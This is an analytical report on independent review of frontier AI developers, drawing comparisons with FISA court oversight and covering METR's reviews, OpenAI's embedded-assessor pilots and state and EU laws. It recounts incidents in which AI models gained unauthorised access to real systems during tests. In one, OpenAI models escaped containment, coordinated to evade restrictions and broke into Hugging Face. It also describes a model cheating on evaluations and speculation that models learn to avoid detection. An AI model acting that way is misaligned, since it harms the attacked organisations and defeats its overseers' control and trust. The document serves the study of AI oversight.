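It is not publicly known whether the Trust used this power for the August report. The terms of METR's October review suggest that it did not result from the Trust using this power. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewer in the formal process must protect confidential information but is otherwise free to publish criticism, whereas Anthropic had a veto over the October review. The policy also asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, and METR's review appeared 67 days after the public version.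 The Trust may instead have asked for a private review, which outsiders might not hear about.

The Trust's power to request a review would matter most when management did not want one. So far Anthropic's executives have sought METR's opinion themselves, which is to their credit, but this means the Trust's power has not been tested.

### METR's inquiry into the incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it planned to work with METR on an independent review. The review appears to cover these incidents and a separate case in which Claude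 Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests with internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An outside reviewer can evidently be useful before reading anything, because the company first has to put its records in order.

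The fourth incident dated from January 2026, when an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system during testing. In March, METR took comfort from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Anthropic did not discover the break-in until five months after that. METR's statement was still correct, since the break-in did not happen in public use, but the absence of known incidents is reassuring only if someone has searched for them thoroughly.

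### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Smaller-scale research continues.

ABC News reported the delay in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said the company had decided to demand a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models, and needed time to protect the weights and improve alignment. He said no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

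In the passage, Amodei wrote that "we" had made the decision and did not mention the RSO, the board, the Trust or METR. Anthropic's policy would have allowed the chief executive and the RSO to make it alone. The timing fits METR's October criticism, because a safety case that depends on a model's limited abilities will not work for a much stronger model. But the company had other reasons to be cautious after a summer of security incidents, and it is unknown how much METR influenced the decision.

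In February Anthropic declined to promise unilateral pauses, arguing that they could make the world less safe, but by November it had paused unilaterally. These positions are compatible, since a company can reasonably stop for six weeks without committing to stop for as long as safety requires. But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and Amodei's announcement of the delay gave no measure outsiders could use in January to tell whether the new standard had been met.

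Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay that uses up much of Anthropic's lead may barely slow the field, because rivals keep training and Anthropic continues its own smaller experiments. The pause on general release also does not stop Anthropic from using new models itself. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

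## Decisions that never reached the reviewer

An approval rate counts only the requests a reviewer receives. If a company starts using a new model internally without asking its reviewer, the rate does not change. Approval rates for surveillance warrants have the same gap, and the best-known example began a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Wiretapping without court orders

On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without FISA court orders, if the agency believed that one party had links to terrorism. The NSA also collected bulk records of who had contacted whom. Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days, normally after the Attorney General had certified that it was lawful.

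On its face, the programme broke the law. Congress had made FISA and the criminal wiretap statutes the "exclusive means" of carrying out this kind of surveillance, and had made it a crime for officials to conduct surveillance outside those statutes. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote the main legal opinion about a month after the programme began, arguing that Congress could not restrict the president's wartime powers in this way. Until 2003 no other lawyer in Yoo's office knew about the programme, so no colleague there could check his argument. The FISA court's presiding judge learned of the programme in early 2002 but had no application to rule on.

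In March 2004, new lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that part of the programme lacked a legal basis. James Comey, then acting Attorney General, refused to certify it. Bush renewed it anyway with the White House counsel's signature. The internal review led him to change the programme only because Comey, the FBI's director and other officials were prepared to resign.

The New York Times revealed the programme on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year. Bush confirmed it the next day and defended it as legal. The government moved the surveillance under the court in stages. The court had already begun approving the bulk collection of internet records in 2004, and it added phone records in 2006. In January 2007 one of its judges approved orders covering the calls and emails themselves. A few months later another judge would not accept such broad terms, so the administration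 turned to Congress, which passed a temporary law that August and created Section 702 in July 2008. The court had regained a role, but it did not rule on individual targets under Section 702.

None of the interceptions made outside the court appear in its statistics, and its approval rate stayed close to 100% throughout. Clarke's explanation of why agencies rarely lose assumes that an agency must either apply or forgo the interception, but after 2001 the government intercepted communications without applying.

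A stricter reviewer can stop fewer bad requests overall if the agency responds by sending it fewer of them. Let *c* be the share of bad requests that reach the reviewer, and *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches. The reviewer then stops *c*·*d* of all bad requests. A court that sees half of them and catches 80% stops 40%. If it becomes strict enough to catch 95%, but the agency then sends it only 40% of its bad requests, it stops 38%. The court would be catching a larger share of the bad requests it received while protecting the public slightly less.

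### National security letters

Congress has deliberately exempted some requests from court approval. For example, the FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain records from phone companies, internet providers, banks and credit agencies. It cannot use the letters to obtain what people said or wrote. A senior FBI official approves each letter, so the FBI reviews its own requests.

The U.S. Department of Justice reported to Congress that the FBI made 29,203 requests through these letters in 2025. That year the government filed 254 final applications with the FISA court for wiretaps and searches, about one for every 115 requests by letter.

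| Records sought by letter, 2025 | Requests | People |
|---|---|---|
| About Americans | 7,519 | 1,962 |
| About foreigners | 14,004 | 3,819 |
| Subscriber details only | 7,680 | 1,690 |

The gap is smaller if we count people. The letters concerned up to 7,471 people, while the court's wiretap orders targeted between 500 and 999. The first figure may count some people more than once, since the FBI counts different spellings of a name separately. A wiretap is also far more intrusive than a list of phone calls, so it makes sense for Congress to reserve judicial review for wiretaps.

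But high volume does not rule out independent approval. Britain's office for communications data authorises roughly ten times as many requests each year. Errors did not fall, however, after it took over from the police. In the United States, nobody outside the executive branch approves the letters in advance, so there is no refusal rate to study.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint reviewer for new models well before most companies had a safety framework. Microsoft says the two companies established the processes of their Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Microsoft has cited GPT-4 as a model that went through this process.

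In 2022 Microsoft was testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, where some users apparently got the model first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval before the test, according to a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald. The board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. Kokotajlo said that even then the board did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

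Microsoft's account has changed. In 2023 it said it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", as quoted in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. Its spokesman Frank Shaw later told The New York Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. But the company eventually confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft's claim that the board reviewed GPT-4 may still be true, if the review came after the test. A list of reviewed models would then include GPT-4 without showing that the company had tested it before the review.

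OpenAI's directors also learned of the test by accident. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation that describes how an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said it was "kind of completely ignored".

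The episode came up again in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee called by Elon Musk's lawyers, testified that the model itself had not been a huge risk. Her concern was that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Precedent seems the right way to judge the episode, because staff who skip a review when little is at stake are more likely to skip one when the model is dangerous.

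In recorded testimony, McCauley described the board's wider difficulty in getting reliable information. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, as the Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. David Schizer, a paid expert on nonprofit governance, was asked to assume that this was true and said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

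It is still unclear whether Microsoft overlooked the review of the India test or chose to skip it. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker investigation, OpenAI advised against the test beforehand, which would make it less likely that Microsoft overlooked the review. Either way, the Deployment Safety Board could not physically prevent Microsoft from running the model.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

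In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The most active was a research model that it never planned to release. Staff had turned off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

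OpenAI's technical report and its summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A model exchanges messages with others and reaches the internet without permission | One internal team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the hacking tests | On-call staff advise that stopping the tests is "not required" |
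| 4–6 July | The models' activity crashes an internal server | Staff take it offline, fix known weaknesses and rebuild it |
| 7 July | | Staff resume the tests |
| 8–13 July | Models get back onto the internet and break into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover its models' role | Staff stop the tests, then block them from running |
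| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 23–29 July | | Staff shut down the research model and its relatives, finding one more version on the 29th |

The decision to resume on 7 July did the most damage. By then, the team that noticed the behaviour in May and the responders on 27 June had both seen models using an unauthorised message board. But the leaders handling the July crash did not know the board existed or understand what the messages meant. They repaired the server without realising that the models had been working together to get around its restrictions. The models were back online within about a day of the restart.

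Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some early signals. The decision of 27 June is easier to defend than it looks now, because anyone running a hacking test expects some alerts about hacking. But responders had traced this activity to an internal server that the models were using to reach other systems, which should have raised the question of whether the test was still contained.

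OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimated that the monitoring it had installed by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI had built some of its best protections for customers and had not yet applied them to the models when they escaped.

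### What the safety committee knew

OpenAI's safety committee, the SSC, can halt a release, but nobody had proposed releasing the research model. A committee that waited for a launch decision would never have had to consider the model.

The public record of the SSC's involvement starts on 21 July, after the attack was over. In its disclosure that day, OpenAI (2026) said that it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson said that the committee was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI promised to take the completed review to the SSC and to its internal Safety Advisory Group. The technical report, published on 26 August, stated in general terms that the investigation and repairs had gone through the company's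 safety governance processes.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the warnings in May and June or the crash in July. It is also not known whether the committee had any say in resuming the tests on 7 July or restarting OpenAI's largest training run on 28 August. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the SSC informed and what the committee did in response. The answers would show whether the committee failed to act on the warnings or never received them.

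### What would have closed each gap

These cases need different remedies. Bush's officials knew the court existed and chose to avoid it. Microsoft could run GPT-4 whether or not the joint board had approved it. At OpenAI, the danger arose during testing, while the committee's clearest power was over release.

The usual remedy for deliberate bypass is a law that permits surveillance only if the reviewer has authorised it. FISA already contained such a rule in 2001, but the rule was not enough by itself. It also needs people outside the agency who will refuse to cooperate without an order. Phone companies could have refused, but several helped the NSA, and in 2008 Congress protected them from the resulting lawsuits. This check is harder to apply to AI developers, because a company testing a model on its own computers may need nobody else's cooperation.

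Making one review process the only route to approval slows urgent work unless the law has an emergency exception, as FISA does. It also creates pressure to widen what the reviewer may approve. With Section 702, Congress restated that FISA was the exclusive route but greatly widened what could be approved under it.

A technical lock would have suited the India test better. Microsoft's systems could have blocked user access to a new model until the Deployment Safety Board had recorded its approval. The FBI's experience suggests that this kind of control works, since changing a default setting in its search systems stopped most accidental searches of Section 702 data. The lock has to cover every copy of the model, including those held by partners, and someone outside the product team has to control the override. The direct drawback is small, mostly a delay to trials that were not urgent. But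 a lock can only confirm that a reviewer gave approval and does not improve the review itself.

The Hugging Face incident is a reason to review internal deployment, including tests and training runs. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have some rules for models they use internally, but none of these rules guarantees that someone independent will look at a dangerous test before it starts.

Developers run too many tests for a part-time committee to approve each one. Delaying tests also makes it harder to keep models safe, because companies use tests to learn which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI said its new restrictions came "at the cost of research velocity", and its largest planned training run was still on hold five weeks after the disclosure.

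A narrower rule would be much less burdensome. Staff could stop a test at any time, but would need independent approval to restart one after a model had escaped its limits. OpenAI has adopted something like the first part of this rule. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who may approve a restart, but has not said whether the SSC must agree. Restarts after serious incidents should be rare enough for a committee to consider each one properly. The two obvious ones in this case were the tests on 7 July and the large training run in late August.

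Independent approval might not have prevented the July attack. A reviewer who heard only from the leaders handling the crash would have had the same incomplete information they did. To learn more, the reviewer would have needed access to the earlier alerts or a way to hear directly from the team that saw the messages in May.

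## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

A few outsiders now have some of the access that a reviewer of OpenAI's hacking tests would have needed. In early 2026 four AI companies let METR study their internal models, and in November OpenAI agreed to let people from four organisations work inside the company. These arrangements are voluntary, and the assessors can criticise what they find but can't stop a test, a training run or a release.

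### METR's industry-wide risk report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers what companies were doing with AI internally, whether or not they planned a release. Most outside evaluations instead start with a model that a company is about to release. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going.

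METR assessed whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

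The Hugging Face incident two months later makes the warning look reasonable. The incident does not quite fit METR's definition, because OpenAI's staff had started the hacking tests themselves, but the models were working together to get around restrictions without their developers' knowledge.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. The companies could not veto the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR more independence than it had in its earlier work with AI companies.

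But any company could leave the project silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. If companies with alarming private reports tend to leave, the public report will make the industry look safer than it is, much as counting only final applications hides the FISA court's refusals.

METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected the design of the project and some of its judgements. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk. Each choice can be justified, but a reader who wanted to know which company was the least careful would get little help.

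### The limits of testing from outside

The better terms did not become the norm. In June METR (2026) evaluated an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under a standard non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

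The evaluation also ran into technical trouble because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based partly on other scores that OpenAI had supplied.

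METR took some comfort from the cheating because OpenAI had noticed misbehaviour by the model and told METR about it, which suggested that the company would notice something worse. METR also listed OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal deployments as a good practice. That monitoring did not cover the hacking tests behind the Hugging Face incident. METR's remark may still have been accurate, since it concerned internal use and not tests. But an assessor who hears about incidents that monitors caught can easily overlook unmonitored activity.

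METR also warned that if later models misbehaved less, they might only have learned to avoid detection. It said ordinary testing before a release could not determine whether this had happened, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems. Apollo Research studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an assessor can't test those by questioning the model.

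### Four pilots at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

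The scope of each pilot is negotiated, but OpenAI controls what the assessors can see. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitors.

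Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI is to provide material including selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records.

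Transluce has published the most complete terms. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, using OpenAI's equipment to review the company's alignment tests. They can request more access during that time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that their access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The two organisations plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027.

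If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to OpenAI's safety committee, the SSC. It can also take concerns directly to the SSC, and will give it the complete, unredacted findings. Sharing these findings may be the most useful term in the agreement, because the SSC can check management's briefings against them.

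### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules matter because the field is small and people move between companies and the groups that assess them. Mikita Balesni, for example, helped found Apollo in 2023 and later worked on alignment tests at OpenAI. An assessor who hopes to work for a company has a reason to be lenient when assessing it.

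OpenAI also reviews and approves each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to vet people before showing them its most sensitive systems, but this power would also let OpenAI turn away a harsh critic. There is no sign that it has done so.

Money is another source of conflict. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. Paid assessors can still worry that unfavorable findings will lose them the next contract. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

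Goodfire is the least like an independent reviewer. Its work may well be valuable, but it is closer to consulting than to oversight, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down.

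### Control over publication

Under the contracts OpenAI described in November 2025, outside assessors needed its written approval to publish, and the terms of the agreement were confidential. In the new pilots, Apollo and Transluce can both explain the conditions they worked under. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the redactions affected its conclusions.

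In September OpenAI also set out the principle that companies should get time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that finding would not increase the danger.

Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it accepted a serious restriction that bars it from publishing results about such models. If Transluce found a problem in a model like the one most active in the Hugging Face attack, it could tell the SSC but not the public.

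### Access by agreement and access by law

British inspectors and the FISA court's amici also depend on seeing other people's files. The main differences concern who controls the access.

| | Embedded assessor at OpenAI | British inspector | FISA court amicus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | An agreement with the company | A statute | A statute and a judge's appointment |
| Who chooses the reviewer | OpenAI | The commissioner's office | The court |
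| What the reviewer can read | What OpenAI agrees to provide | The agency's records | The application, earlier rulings and other material the court considers relevant |
| Contact with staff | Limited, and different for each assessor | Interviews | No independent investigation |
| Who settles disputes over access | OpenAI's executives or the SSC | The commissioner, who can compel disclosure | The judge |

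Embedded assessors see much more of the evidence than an amicus does. Apollo's team, for example, can examine training data and run its own tests. But embedded assessors have less secure access than an inspector. The British commissioner could rely on legal power in his dispute with the Foreign Office, while an assessor at OpenAI would have to persuade the company or its safety committee.

### Talking to OpenAI's staff

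The sharpest criticism of the pilots is that assessors have too little contact with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can speak freely only to people on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

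Assessors also have difficulty using what employees tell them. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

Some restrictions are reasonable. An employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, so it is sensible to require corroboration. METR also works with OpenAI's competitors, so a careless conversation could pass on commercial secrets. The rule about unapproved contacts is harder to defend, because the people with the most to tell an assessor may not want their managers to know they are talking.

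Reviewers benefit from speaking to staff because documents contain only what their authors chose to write down. The FBI's files had this weakness, and so did the information that reached the leaders who restarted OpenAI's hacking tests in July. In a letter of 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the letter, which cited The New York Times, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, adds that OpenAI did not mention those warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from one of the lawmakers. An assessor who could speak privately to either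 employee might have learned of the monitoring gap before the attack.

### The October dismissals

OpenAI's staff also had a recent reason to be careful about talking to outsiders. On 1 October the company confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni. It said in a statement to CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

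Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three dismissed employees, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

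Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in a letter to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that OpenAI had been developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He said that senior people at OpenAI knew about and supported this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case involved an executive's emails, which she had been given access to for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

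OpenAI rejected their account. In a statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation that found violations of clear policies. According to Constantin, the company had reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

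Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. Both sides could be partly right. If the rules were changing during the investigation, Korbak could have broken one while doing what he took to be his job. Disappearing messages are common among people who care about privacy, but they make it harder for an employer to check what someone shared.

Whichever side is right, an employee who knows that OpenAI fired METR's main contact, but not which rule he broke, may decide it is safest to tell assessors as little as possible. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access. OpenAI did keep working with METR, and at least some employees know from the approved lists that they may talk to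 assessors. But the pilots give assessors much less access than Altman had promised three weeks before the dismissals.

### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. OpenAI signed its agreements about two months after Altman's promise, whereas Congress took two years after Edward Snowden's leaks to give the FISA court its amici. Assessors and companies can also try out terms and change them, which is useful when nobody yet knows what a good assessment involves. METR supported its June evaluation partly because the two sides could experiment without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

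A company may also share more with people it trusts. OpenAI told METR about misbehaviour by its own model, and four competitors gave METR models that they had not released. A company that expected a penalty for each admission might answer only the exact questions it was asked. Assessment also takes rare skills, and an assessor that understands how models learn can ask better questions than a generalist inspector.

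These benefits depend on the company wanting an honest assessment. A developer that can choose the assessor, approve its staff and decide whether to invite it back has a lot of influence without editing the report. METR acknowledged softening some of its choices to protect its relationships, even though the companies could not veto the final text. The developer with the most to hide can also decline to take part.

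Transluce will publish what access it requested from OpenAI, which requests the company declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This puts modest pressure on OpenAI, which will have to weigh each refusal against the embarrassment of having it published, but Transluce cannot report refusals of access it did not know to request.

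## Laws and proposals for compulsory outside review

Outside assessors depend on a company's goodwill unless a law gives them the right to see its models and records. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made some scrutiny compulsory. A law can require a company to disclose information, to let an outsider assess its models, or to get permission before a release. Agents need permission for a wiretap, but no American or European law yet requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model.

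### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

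Developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This partly covers decisions that a release committee never sees. But California's *SB 53* exempts these summaries, along with incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, from the state's public records law, and no official has to approve the internal use that the summaries describe.

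The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. But a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to write a vague one. Six months after the law took effect, xAI replaced its numerical limits with an overall judgement, which is harder to violate. There is no evidence that the law caused the change.

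New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main difference is that developers will report incidents to the state's financial regulator, where a new office will administer the act and can write rules under it. That could let New York require more detail without new legislation. Law firms' summaries of the penalties do not quite agree. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, the same as California's, while Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists penalties among the points on which the two laws differ.

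OpenAI also wants companies to be required to notify any organisation whose security their models breach during testing (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This would be useful, but a company can only report a break-in it knows about. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack several days before OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

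Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it is the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report. Illinois also requires developers to report most critical incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

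Audits have had the best results in the record of warrant oversight. The Justice Department's inspector general found hundreds of errors by comparing individual claims in surveillance applications with the underlying files. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which may or may not lead them to check a company's claims against its records in the same way. An auditor who checks only whether staff completed each step of the company's framework could give a good report to a company whose test results are wrong.

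A yearly audit will also come too late for many decisions. OpenAI released at least three new models between July and November 2026. At that pace, an auditor would be reviewing several generations of models, some no longer in use. The findings could still improve the next decision, as the Page report did when it led the FBI to change its procedures.

### Outside evaluators under the EU's code

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk". These companies can show compliance by following a code of practice. Experts appointed by the EU published its safety chapter in July 2025 (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Signatories must do their own testing and also ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in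 AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*).

A signatory chooses its own outside evaluator, and it can skip the evaluation if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The case for similarity rests partly on benchmark scores, which are a weak guide to how a model behaves when it recognises a test or finds a way to cheat. The second exception is reasonable while so few groups can do this work, but it gives companies a reason not to look very hard for an evaluator.

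The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales. A company does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission is much like an inspector who visits after surveillance has begun, except that the Commission can order a halt.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents in which their models escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. By 6 December it had not opened a formal investigation of either company. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies, though formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

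The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers questioned this reading. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can act on a model sold in Europe but may be unable to act when a model attacks a European company during testing.

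### Government testing before release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute both test some frontier models before release. They do so by agreement with the developers, and neither has the legal power to block a release.

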